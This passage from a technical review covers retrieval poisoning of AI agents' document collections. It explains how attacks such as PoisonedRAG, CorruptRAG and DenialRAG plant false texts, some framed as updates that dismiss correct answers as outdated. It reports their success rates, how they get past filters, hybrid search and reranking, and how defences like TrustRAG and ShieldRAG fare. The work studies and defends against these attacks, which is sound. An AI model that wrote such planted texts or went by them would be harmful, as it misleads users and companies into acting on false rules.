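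Choosing the right document is also only part of an agent's job. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 tasks based on the work of a payments company, with 789 documents that included current and historical rules. Claude Opus 5 completed 64% of the tasks without breaking a rule, and GPT-6 Sol completed 61.3%. Giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the applicable documents directly raised its success rate only from 43.3% to 50%, so perfect version control would not have prevented many of its failures. Giving it all the customer's information at the start raised the rate to 70%.

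The case for relying on a capable agent is strongest when someone has already marked the old documents clearly. Devanathan and colleagues note that the contradictory pages in their small collection all carried dates or words such as "draft", whereas real company files often contain contradictions with no such clues. A useful next test would be to give an agent the files from VersionRAG's software collection, with the version labels removed from half of them, and compare its answers with those of the plain filter. That would show how much the agent depends on people to label the documents.

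## PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG: false documents planted in a corpus

Version labels and dates help an agent only if the people who write them are honest. Suppose a supplier with a risk score of 75 wants to pass the check in the vendor example, where the current limit is 50. If the supplier can get one page into the company's documents, they could write there that the limit of 50 is out of date and the new limit is 80.

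Researchers have tested this kind of attack since 2024, mostly on systems that answer factual questions from large public collections. Their results show how easily a false text can determine a system's answer once it is in the collection. There is much less evidence on how often attackers manage to plant one.

### Being retrieved and being believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set two conditions for a planted text. The search has to retrieve it, and the model then has to give the answer the attacker wants. Let $q$ be the question, $D$ the genuine texts, $p$ the planted text and $y$ the false answer. If the system reads the $k$ texts most similar to the question, the conditions are

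$$p \in \text{top}_k(q, D \cup \{p\}) \quad \text{and} \quad M(q, \{p\}) = y$$

where $M(q, \{p\})$ is the model's answer when $p$ is its only source. A text that misleads the model on its own is more likely to mislead it when genuine passages are present too, but it still has to win against them.

A text can easily meet one condition and fail the other. A copy of a question is the text most similar to it, but contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted only copies of the questions, the search retrieved every copy, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. When they planted false passages without the question, the search retrieved about half of them, and the system gave the attacker's answer 69% of the time. Combining the question with a false passage raised this to 97%.

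The earlier example with two-number vectors shows why repeating the question works. The question's vector was (4, 3), and the old policy ranked first with a score of 0.96. A planted chunk that repeated the question and added a false limit might have the vector (15, 8). Its score would be (4 × 15 + 3 × 8) / (5 × 17) = 0.99, so it would outrank every genuine document.

### PoisonedRAG: five texts per question

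Zou and colleagues used three public collections, two drawn from Wikipedia, with 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and one from web pages, with 8.8 million. They chose 100 questions from each collection and planted five false texts per question. GPT-4 wrote these texts, which were about 30 words long and took one to three attempts each on average.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the rate was 97%, 99% and 91% on the three collections. The millions of genuine texts gave little protection, because the search passes the model only the few texts that best match the question.

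However, the system retrieved only five passages per question, and the attacker had planted five. On the smallest collection, 96% of the passages that reached the model were false. When the system retrieved more than five, genuine passages got in and the success rate fell. The high success rates therefore mainly show that a model will answer from false sources when it is given almost nothing else. The models are also old now, and PoisonedRAG matters mostly as the baseline for later attacks.

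### CorruptRAG: one text that claims to be an update

Planting five coordinated texts for every question takes a lot of work, and somebody may notice them. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore limited the attacker to one text per question, an attack they call CorruptRAG. That text has to outweigh as many as four genuine passages, although usually fewer of them contain the answer. In a sample of 50 ordinary searches, most returned fewer than three relevant passages.

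The planted text repeats the question, describes the correct answer as an error found in many outdated documents, and adds that the latest data supports the false answer. It contains no command to the model, so it reads like a correction. In a second variant, a language model rewrites this text into a more natural passage that can also affect related questions. The attacker must know the question and its correct answer, but needs no access to the other documents, the search software or the model.

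Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptRAG on 100 questions from each of the three collections that Zou and colleagues had used, again with five passages retrieved. The simpler variant succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection and on which model answered (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini). The rewritten variant succeeded 85% to 97% of the time. PoisonedRAG's success rate was 52% to 83% when it was also limited to one text.

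CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 30, even though the extra passages were all genuine. This is probably because the planted text explains why the genuine passages disagree with it. For example, if three genuine documents give a vendor limit of 50, a false page that only gives the limit as 80 is outnumbered three to one. But if the false page also says that many older documents still give the limit as 50, the three genuine documents seem to confirm that claim.

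### How CorruptRAG fared against four defences

Zhang and colleagues tried four defences on questions from the smallest collection. Rewording the question before the search reduced the simpler variant's success rate only from 97% to 91%, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the exact wording. Adding a warning to the prompt, a defence designed to stop planted commands, left the rate unchanged at 94%.

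In the third defence, a language model inspected the texts for signs of an attack. It caught 95% of texts that contained open instructions on what to answer, but only about 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. It also wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts, so it was more likely to flag a clean text than one of CorruptRAG's.

This isn't surprising, since the detector came from work on planted commands and CorruptRAG's text contains none. A stricter detector that rejected any text calling earlier documents outdated could also reject a company's honest revision notices, such as the cream factory's note that version 4 of the cooling procedure replaces version 3. A list of forbidden words wouldn't work either, because the attack still succeeded when Zhang and colleagues removed words such as "outdated" and "latest" one at a time. Filters built specifically for planted documents need their own tests.

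The fourth defence, adding more correct documents, reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG with one text from 69% to 14%, but that of CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80%. A company can't rely on repeating the right answer if the false document already describes that answer as outdated.

### A text can't vouch for itself

CorruptRAG exploits behaviour that companies want. Ahmed and colleagues found that a model usually switches to the current answer when the text states an end date for the old guidance, but an attacker can state a false date. A genuine revision and a planted one might even match word for word, and then no model could tell them apart by reading them. They differ in who issued the text and whether that person had the authority to do so.

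Software that tracks replacements can make the problem worse. Bacellar's method of dropping superseded documents works only if the list of replacements comes from a reliable record. If the software instead builds the list from statements in the documents themselves, an attacker could plant a page $p$ stating that it replaces the genuine policy $d$, which creates the link $d \rightsquigarrow p$. The software would then remove $d$ and pass only $p$ to the model, so the attacker wouldn't need to make $p$ more convincing than $d$.

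A statement in a document that it is current is therefore no evidence that it is. In a drug factory, version 4 of a procedure replaces version 3 because the quality unit approved it, and the title page only records that approval. An agent's corpus needs a similar record of approvals, kept where the people who write the documents can't change it.

### Results on newer models

Later attacks use the same idea. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents its planted document as an update to existing knowledge, and *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) explains away the correct answer in more detail. In its example, someone asks how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23, but the planted passage gives 24 and attributes the "misconception" of 23 to older summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

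Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four earlier attacks on eight models, using 100 questions from each of the same three collections. The attacker could plant one text of at most 100 words. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the collections for three of the attacks and four of the more capable models. The CorruptRAG figures are for the rewritten variant.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text (states the false answer) | CorruptRAG (claims to be newer) | DenialRAG (explains away the correct answer) |
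|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% | 41–61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% | 62–77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% | 31–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 46–60% | 48–60% |

GPT-5.5 was fairly resistant to plain falsehoods and to DenialRAG's detailed explanations, but much less resistant to CorruptRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a disputed fact against what it learned in training, but can't use that knowledge to rule out a later change. This is worrying for company documents, because a model probably never learned details such as a company's vendor limit and so can't check a false one against its training.

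Newer models weren't consistently safer. CorruptRAG succeeded much more often against GPT-5.2 than against the older GPT-4o. Another attack, which asserts the false answer more forcefully, succeeded 91% to 99% of the time against GPT-5.2 but 53% to 57% against GPT-5.5. Changing models could therefore make a company more vulnerable to one attack and less vulnerable to another.

The exact success rates should be read with caution because they differ between studies. Zhang and colleagues reported 85% to 89% for the rewritten CorruptRAG on GPT-4o, whereas Zhurekbay and colleagues found 36% to 57% for the same attack, model and collections. One reason may be that Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, which makes the attack harder. However, they counted any response containing the false answer as a success, even if it mentioned the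 answer only to reject it. Comparisons between attacks within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested a more dangerous kind of false text on five models. In 15 scenarios, the planted text gave harmful technical advice, such as switching off login checks during an emergency. The attack succeeded in 46.7% of scenarios with GPT-5.3, 53.3% with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 93.3% with Llama 4. Thornton placed the planted texts among five genuine ones without running a search, so these figures measure only whether the model repeated the advice.

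The gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude is only two of 15 scenarios and could easily be chance, but Llama 4's result is far enough from the rest to be meaningful. The measure also overstates some of the harm because it matched the model's words against the planted text. A separate AI judge found a safety violation in only one of Claude's 15 answers. Claude had probably repeated some of the advice without recommending it.

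All these tests used single questions. In the *DRNOISE* experiment, agents were free to keep searching, and a single false document still misled them. There is therefore little reason to count on an agent to correct such errors by searching again when something looks wrong.

### Mixed keyword and vector search

A company can also try to keep false texts from reaching the model, for instance by combining vector search with keyword search. In Thornton's version, the score of a document $d$ for a question $q$ is

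$$\text{score}(q, d) = \alpha\, v(q, d) + (1 - \alpha)\, b(q, d)$$

where $v$ is the vector score and $b$ the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance, and $\alpha = 1$ is pure vector search.

Thornton's attack used two texts, a mostly harmless one and one with the dangerous advice. Software adjusted their wording to bring their vectors closer to those of the target questions. In a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security, pure vector search placed both texts in the top five in 19 of 50 attacks. Mixed search never did so at the three weights tested (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), because the adjusted texts resembled the question in meaning but shared too few of its exact words.

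The zero for mixed search counts only attacks in which both texts were retrieved, so it doesn't rule out that mixed search retrieved the dangerous text by itself. Pure vector search retrieved at least one of the two texts in 36 of the 50 attacks.

Thornton also built an attack aimed at both kinds of search. In a smaller sample of 2,000 posts, it got both texts retrieved in all 25 attempts at every weight. In 20% to 44% of attempts, depending on the weight, the texts also stayed out of most harmless searches, where somebody might have noticed them. Thornton didn't test CorruptRAG, but it would probably get past mixed search without adjustment because its text already contains the question word for word.

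Attackers do better when they know which embedding model a company uses. Thornton tried three attacks on a collection of 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Texts tuned for other collections were never retrieved, but texts tuned with the vendor collection's own embedding model ranked first or second every time. It may not be hard to find out which model is in use. Zou and colleagues point out that ChatRTX, a retrieval program from Nvidia, uses a publicly available embedding model by default.

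### Chunking and reranking

Early experiments often stored each text whole and passed the search results straight to the model. Many working systems divide documents into chunks and then use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved chunk and reorders the chunks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG on six models with and without these steps. With both steps, the attack's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%.

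Nie and colleagues give two reasons. Chunking can split a planted document so that no single chunk contains both the question and the false answer, and a reranker ranks passages that answer the question directly higher. Splitting should mainly affect long documents. PoisonedRAG's original passages were about 30 words plus the question, which would usually fit in the largest chunks tested (512 characters). An attacker who keeps a false page to one short paragraph may therefore avoid having it split.

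Nie and colleagues then designed an attack in which each part of the document makes sense and supports the false answer by itself. With chunking and reranking in place, it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. The attacker needed openly available models similar to those in the target system, but not the system itself. They didn't test CorruptRAG, which uses a short, direct statement of an answer, and rerankers tend to rank such passages highly.

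Mixed search and reranking are still worth using because both can improve ordinary results, and they may stop a careless attacker. But they are a poor substitute for controlling the collection, since each defends against the attacks its designers had in mind, and in both studies a redesigned attack got through.

### How a false document gets in

Every experiment so far gave the attacker a place in the collection. A success rate of 97% is therefore the share of targeted questions that go wrong after the attacker has got in, which is quite different from the chance that a company's agent is wrong. The full chain is

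$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{entry}) \times P(\text{retrieval after entry}) \times P(\text{belief after retrieval})$$

For example, Thornton's figures for pure vector search and GPT-5.3 would give 0.38 × 0.467, or about 18%, for a text that is already in the collection. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of attacks. None of the studies measures the chance that a planted text gets into the collection, which must vary widely between a public website and a locked archive.

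Attackers can plant false documents most easily through public web pages. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and adds misleading text. Such a page can do harm even if its claims don't affect the model's answer, because it may displace a genuine source from the search results. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia articles. However, other editors might soon notice a paragraph that repeats a question and dismisses all earlier sources.

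A company's internal wiki has fewer possible attackers but may also have fewer people watching. Zhurekbay and colleagues list company wikis, shared documents and imported material among the places where someone could insert a text. The attacker might be an employee or someone with an employee's password. Amazon's outdated wiki page did not involve an attack, but if nobody checks a page for outdated information, they probably won't check it for false information either.

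Documents from outside companies are harder to control because outsiders are allowed to write them. The supplier in the vendor example may have to upload a compliance statement with its application. If the company indexes applicants' files together with its own policies, the supplier can add a paragraph about "the current risk limit" without any unauthorized access. Keeping applicants' files in a separate index would prevent this more reliably than relying on a model to spot the paragraph. Imported manuals carry a similar risk if software copies each new version automatically. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studies attacks through outside documents on AI security agents that consult public write-ups of software flaws.

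An attacker can also hide a false document inside a genuine one. *False RAG Entry Injection*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, describes content written so that the model mistakes part of a retrieved document for a separate search result. Because the false document isn't separate in the database, monitoring tools may miss it, a company's inventory would list only the genuine document, and nobody can delete the false one directly. Approving documents before they are added helps only if the approver sees all the text that the software will index, including any that is invisible on the page.

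An agent with a lasting memory can plant the false text itself. Chu cites MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only asks the agent questions, yet 98.2% of attempts to insert false records into its memory succeeded. A planted web page can also alter an agent's memory, and TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a version in which the text is hidden on the page. Restricting who may edit the policy folder does not prevent either attack.

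The attacker must also guess what people will ask, which is easy for a fixed procedure like vendor approval and harder for open-ended research. The software company Salesforce describes tests that reflect this difficulty. In one, its researchers plant a document tailored to each question. In another, which they consider closer to real attacks, they split the question into facts and plant a document about each.

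### Real incidents in 2025 and 2026

Confirmed cases are few, and those on the public record involve the open web. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in an incident database, traces the story to a coordinated campaign on Reddit. The answer cited invented news, which suggests that the system retrieved the story rather than learning it in training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) puts the Reddit group's following at 46,000. A campaign that size has far more resources behind it than the single text in the experiments, but its claim was also much easier to disprove than a false vendor limit.

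Another entry in the same database, OECD's *AI Chatbots Manipulated to Spread Misinformation via Simple Online Tricks* (2026), describes how researchers got ChatGPT and Google's AI to repeat false claims by publishing them online. This demonstration shows that the method works on widely used products, but not how often criminals use it.

Fraud may be the more common motive. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (September 2026) reported that chatbots and AI search tools were directing people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A false telephone number suits this kind of attack well because it is short, it answers a predictable question, and customers can't tell it is wrong by looking at it.

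No public report from these two years appears to confirm that someone planted a false document in a company's private corpus and misled its agent. Such attacks may be rare, because an insider who can edit the vendor policy often has simpler ways to commit fraud. Many companies also wouldn't recognise one, because without a log of the passages an agent read, a planted vendor limit would look like an ordinary model mistake. A company can at least compare its index with its inventory of approved documents and ask who added anything that appears only in the index.

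## Filters that look for planted documents after retrieval

When an agent reads supplier files, a wiki open to all staff or the public web, the company has no inventory of approved documents to check the index against, and approving every page would be slow. Some researchers therefore leave the collection open and look for planted passages after the search, just before the model answers. The filter has to check only the five or ten passages retrieved for each question, however large the collection is.

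### Answering from each passage separately

CorruptRAG works by telling the model that the other passages are outdated, which should be harder if the model never sees the passages together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence based on this idea, called RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages. Software then counts the keywords in these answers, drops the rare ones, and prompts the model for a final answer based only on the rest. Each keyword counts once per answer, so repetition within a planted passage can't increase its influence.

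For some questions, this method comes with a mathematical guarantee. The simplest case is a vote between fixed answers. Suppose the genuine passages give $v_1$ votes to the leading answer and $v_2$ to the runner-up, and the attacker can plant at most $m$ passages. The leading answer is certain to win if

$$v_1 - v_2 > m$$

In the vendor example, four genuine passages might give the limit as 50 and one old policy might give it as 70. The lead is three votes, so one planted passage can't change the result. RobustRAG answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news correctly when not under attack. Xiang and colleagues proved that it would still answer 38% correctly under attack, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked.

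The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. Company rules often won't meet this condition, because good document control keeps each rule in one place. If only one passage gives the current limit, a single planted passage can tie the vote. Old versions can also be counted, so three archived policies with a limit of 70 would outvote the current one even without an attacker. RobustRAG doesn't use dates to correct this, because an attacker can falsify them.

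### Filtering and resolving conflicts

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter designed to cope with several planted passages at once. The first stage sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their vectors and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. This works because attackers often generate several passages from the same instructions. In the second stage, the model writes down information from its training that bears on the question, compares this with the remaining passages, discards conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from the source it rates as more reliable.

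The second stage is needed when there is only one planted passage, because the first stage has no near-copies to detect. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, a single planted passage succeeded 73% of the time without a defence, 50% with the first stage alone, and 9% with both stages. TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary retrieval.

TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly even when every retrieved passage was false. Those correct answers must have come from the model's memory, which is unlikely to include a private company's vendor limit.

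The first stage can also remove genuine documents. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested it on questions about financial reports, where it caught 99% of the planted passages but removed 66.5% of the genuine ones. Financial reports probably repeat a lot of wording, as do successive versions of a procedure. *GuardRAG* (2026), a newer filter that also removes suspicious groups of passages, has the same two weaknesses. It may miss a few isolated planted passages and remove genuine ones that closely agree.

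### Detectors based on retrieval scores

Checking only the search scores takes less computation. A planted passage that repeats the question may score far above the others, as in 0.99, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57. A detector measures the gap or spread in the scores, and the system declines to answer if the result exceeds a limit set from ordinary searches.

But an attacker can defeat this detector by planting more passages. Five planted passages might score 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97, leaving no noticeable gap.

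Other detectors examine the model's internal activity. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, trained one to recognise the patterns that appear when a model gives an attacker's answer. It caught about 98% of these answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones. The models tested were small, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see this activity.

### Comparing answers with and without a defence

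Researchers usually judge a defence by how many attacks it stops, but a defence can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, therefore saved four answers to each question, one for each combination of with or without planted passages and with or without the defence. They kept the question, the attacker's chosen answer and the model the same across all four.

A prevented failure is a question on which the system gives the attacker's answer without the defence but not with it. An introduced failure is the reverse. If $P$ is the share of questions with prevented failures and $J$ the share with introduced ones, the net benefit is

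$$N = P - J$$

The evaluation used 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, the undefended system's answers contained the attacker's chosen answer 60 times. TrustRAG prevented 20 of these failures but introduced 20 others, so the net benefit was zero. Counting only the prevented failures would have made it look as if TrustRAG stopped a third of the attacks.

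That result came from string matching, which counts any answer containing the attacker's words as a success for the attacker. If the attacker wants the system to name Mike Mushok as the singer of the band Staind, the reply "One passage names Mike Mushok, but this seems to be wrong" still counts. Dahal and Xiong checked all 40 changed answers by hand. They confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented failures but 6 of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14, TrustRAG had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

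They also used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The table shows how many of 100 answers endorsed it. "Keyword vote" is a version of RobustRAG, and "Warning" is an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Questions and planted passages | No defence | Keyword vote | Warning | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
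| HotpotQA, five | 77 | 58 | 76 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, one | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Natural Questions, five | 59 | 47 | 65 | 2 |

By this measure, TrustRAG was clearly the best of the three, although string matching had shown no net benefit in the first row. The judge reached no decision on about a tenth of the answers in that row, so the exact figures are less reliable than the large differences. In a human-checked sample, it agreed with people on 64 of the 69 answers it decided.

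The warning made three of the four results worse. Dahal and Xiong don't establish why, but a planted passage that answers the question directly may look more reliable than genuine passages that answer it only in part. Zhang and colleagues had found that a different warning made no difference to CorruptRAG. A company can't safely assume that telling an agent to be careful is harmless.

The score detectors failed when planted passages filled the search results. On HotpotQA, they caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage and none of 96 with five. On Natural Questions, the better detector caught 36 of 64 with one passage, but only 1 of 92 with five. In 91 of those 92 attacks, at least one passage was enough by itself for the attack to succeed, but the others helped crowd out genuine passages and hide the difference in scores.

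It is unclear how much TrustRAG harms ordinary answers. In a test without planted passages, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answers were correct for 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions and 139 of 200 Natural Questions questions. The answers were often long explanations, which are hard to compare with a short reference answer. Zhou and colleagues had reported little or no loss of accuracy, but even an accurate answer may be too long and hedged for an agent that needs a number to act on.

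All the defences in the table ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and Dahal and Xiong adapted the defences instead of reproducing them exactly. A stronger model might resolve conflicts better, although newer models weren't consistently safer in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests. The results support testing a defence in all four conditions more strongly than they predict how well it would protect a current agent.

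### ShieldRAG and mixed attacks

An attacker can also make planted passages less alike by writing them in different ways. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, tested this by mixing passages from three attack methods. Their defence, ShieldRAG, has three stages:

1. It removes passages that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question, and the model answers from each remaining passage separately.
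2. It turns each of these candidate answers into a new search, which excludes the passages that produced the candidates.
3. The model removes unsupported claims from the new passages, then combines what is left with its own knowledge.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with five planted passages per question. MS MARCO is a set of questions from a web search engine. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, followed by the attack success rate.

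| System | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 10%, 88% | 30%, 64% | 36%, 66% |
| RobustRAG | 12%, 84% | 29%, 58% | 35%, 56% |
| TrustRAG | 45%, 21% | 68%, 13% | 75%, 14% |
| ShieldRAG | 57%, 14% | 77%, 5% | 80%, 10% |
| No documents at all | 56%, – | 81%, – | 82%, – |

ShieldRAG was the best defence on all three sets, but the model did about as well, or slightly better, without any documents (last row). GPT-4o's results were similar in tests with one attack method at a time: its accuracy with ShieldRAG was between one point below and five points above its accuracy without documents. ShieldRAG mostly prevented the planted passages from making the model worse. That is useful for a public chatbot, but a company gives its agent documents to supply information the model lacks.

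In one of the paper's examples, someone asks how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had, and planted passages give the answer as five. ShieldRAG's second search finds nothing useful, so the model correctly answers "four" from memory.

The second search could even replace a correct answer with an outdated one. Suppose the first search finds the only document with a company's current limit of 50. ShieldRAG uses it to produce a candidate answer, then excludes it from the second search. The final answer must come from other documents, which might include the archived policy with a limit of 70. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs enough clean evidence elsewhere in the collection. It also makes about nine model calls per question and takes nearly five times as long as ordinary retrieval.

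### When the attacker knows about the filter

Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew ShieldRAG's limits on shared words and used GPT-4o to rewrite the planted passages to meet those limits. With up to ten rewrites per question, the attack success rate on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%. ShieldRAG resisted this fairly well, but the attacker didn't use the system's final answers to improve the passages further.

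Other filters may depend on a quirk of the test data. PoisonedRAG's passages begin with an exact copy of the question, so a filter can score well by detecting the copy. Kumar and Sahaym built a detector that did little more than check a passage for the question's words. It caught every planted passage in their Natural Questions test and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the genuine ones.

They then deleted the copied question and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of the planted passages, but the published filter RAGuard now missed 76% of them, up from 19%. TrustRAG's first stage missed only 7%. But in a separate test on medical questions, it went from missing none to missing 83% after the researchers padded the planted passages with shuffled words to match the length of genuine ones.

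Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations, at least eight of which used planted passages containing the question. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how many genuine passages the filter wrongly removed at the setting it would use in practice. A company choosing a filter should ask for that figure first, since most of its searches will probably involve no attack.

### Tracing an answer to a passage

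To find the passage that caused a suspicious answer, an investigator can remove passages and ask the question again. In Dahal and Xiong's test with five planted passages on Natural Questions, the attack caused 90 new failures, and 87 disappeared when the researchers removed the planted passages.

Tracing software can narrow the search for planted documents. RAGForensics uses a language model to look for the texts responsible for an answer that someone already suspects. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a faster method that runs before the system answers. It measures how strongly each word in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin an answer. If the same influential words appear in several passages, TRACE repeats the test with those words and raises an alarm if the pattern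 persists.

With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TRACE at a sensitive setting caught 99% of attacks in 1.2 seconds per question, while RAGForensics caught 96% in nine seconds. At a more balanced setting, across three models and three sets of questions, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions.

Even that rate would produce far too many false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose an agent answers 10,000 questions a day and ten involve an attack. TRACE would catch about nine of them and raise more than 1,300 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a first screen, with a further check before anyone acts on an alarm.

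TRACE also can't distinguish passages that agree because they are planted from passages that agree because they are right. In a small test on questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, its false alarm rate rose to 39%. It isn't designed to catch a single planted passage, such as CorruptRAG's, because a single passage gives it no repetition to detect.

### Filters compared with approval

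Filters can examine text that nobody has had time to approve, such as a news page published an hour ago. They may also catch false text that an approver missed in a supplier's manual. Extending approval to the open web would mean reading an enormous number of pages. Filters therefore allow a collection to stay fairly open when independent sources cover the same subject or the model's training covered it well.

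A company's own rules rarely meet those conditions. When two pages give different vendor limits, an approval record can show which limit the company adopted, but a filter can't. Kumar and Sahaym state that their filters aren't meant to catch convincing falsehoods from legitimate sources.

An agent could therefore take limits, prices and procedures only from approved documents, and use filters on supplier files and web pages. If a filter flags an approved document, the system should alert the document's owner instead of silently removing it. Otherwise a false alarm could hide the current policy and leave the agent with only an old one. In Devanathan and colleagues' test, most of the agents followed a retired note in that situation.

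## ContextNest and CERN: approval and validity dates built into the corpus

A company that wants its agent to take limits and prices only from approved documents has to record which documents are approved, and the basic search index has no place for this. ContextNest, the document store behind the vendor example, adds an approval step so that an agent receives only published versions. In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) plan to add validity dates too, for an assistant at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The agent in Ahn and Kim's *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) takes its facts from an approved list of single statements instead of from documents.

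The three projects are at different stages.

| Project | Built | Measured | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextNest | A document store with version histories and records of use | Answers to 40 questions, and the consistency of searches for 50 | A test of tamper detection, and saved copies of live data |
| CERN assistant | No working system reported | No results reported | The whole system, including validity dates |
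| Approved list of facts | An agent that briefs investors on Korean companies | Whether its answers followed the rules | A check that the approved facts are correct |

### From draft to audit record

ContextNest keeps its documents in a folder called a vault. Each document is a text file with a header that gives its title, author, version number, subject tags and status, which is either "draft" or "published". Sulpovar and colleagues describe how a new version reaches an agent. For the vendor policy, the steps would be:

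1. A risk manager writes version 2, which lowers the limit from 70 to 50. It starts as a draft.
2. A steward, the person responsible for that document, reviews it.
3. The steward publishes it, and version 2 replaces version 1 as the one agents receive.
4. The software creates a checkpoint, a numbered list of every published document and its version at that moment.
5. The procurement agent asks for the vendor policy and receives version 2.
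6. The software logs the document's address, version and author, the checkpoint number, and the times of the last edit and of the agent's access.

A company can appoint a steward for one document, a folder, a tag or the whole vault. The narrowest appointment applies, and the steward of the whole vault covers everything else, so every document has a steward.

The checkpoint lets an auditor see what the agent could have read as well as what it did read. If the log shows that the agent approved a vendor at checkpoint 12, the auditor can rebuild the whole vault as it stood then. The auditor might find a second policy that was also in force but that the agent never opened.

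The document header has no field for an effective date. In the cream factory, operators had to follow version 3 of the cooling procedure for two weeks after the quality unit approved version 4. ContextNest would give agents version 4 as soon as someone published it, so someone at the factory would have to hold it back and remember to publish it on the right day.

Records of live data are also incomplete. When an agent fetches something from another service, such as a list of open support tickets, the log keeps a short code computed from the result but not the result. The code can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from it. Sulpovar and colleagues have specified a way to save copies but haven't yet built it. It would keep copies for 30 days by default, so the auditor in the vendor example, who arrived after six months, would find the copy gone unless someone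 had chosen to keep it longer.

### Who may publish

In ContextNest's governed mode, people can't publish versions they wrote, even if they are stewards with approval rights. Drug makers apply the same principle, separation of duties, through an independent quality unit. ContextNest's rule is weaker because it requires only a different person, so two colleagues with the same deadline could approve each other's drafts.

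Governed mode is also off by default. When it is off, the software approves each new document as soon as someone creates it. That suits one person's notes, but if a company forgets to turn governed mode on, a document can be marked "published" without anyone having reviewed it.

The software's documentation emphasizes convenience more than the research paper does. In the April 2026 version of PromptOwl's *Context Nest*, the commands for adding and updating a document publish it automatically, as do the tools AI agents use to write to the vault. An agent that recorded the wrong vendor limit could therefore pass it to every other agent.

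By September, PromptOwl's *Context Nest* offered approvals and restricted publishing through the company's cloud service, but adding or updating a document still published it automatically. The bulk import tool also publishes documents, 10,000 in about two minutes, which leaves no time for review. Another option lets an agent include drafts in its queries. A company would need to control which of these tools its agents can use.

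One September addition is closer to document control because it lets a company hold edits made to a file outside the software as suggestions until a person approves or rejects them. Anyone who rejects an edit must give a reason.

A more serious problem is that deleting a document also deletes its version history, according to both versions of the documentation. An audit record could then name a version that no longer exists, and a drug maker would lose superseded procedures it has to keep for years. A company that needs old versions should block deletion or keep separate backups.

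### How a chain of hashes exposes a later edit

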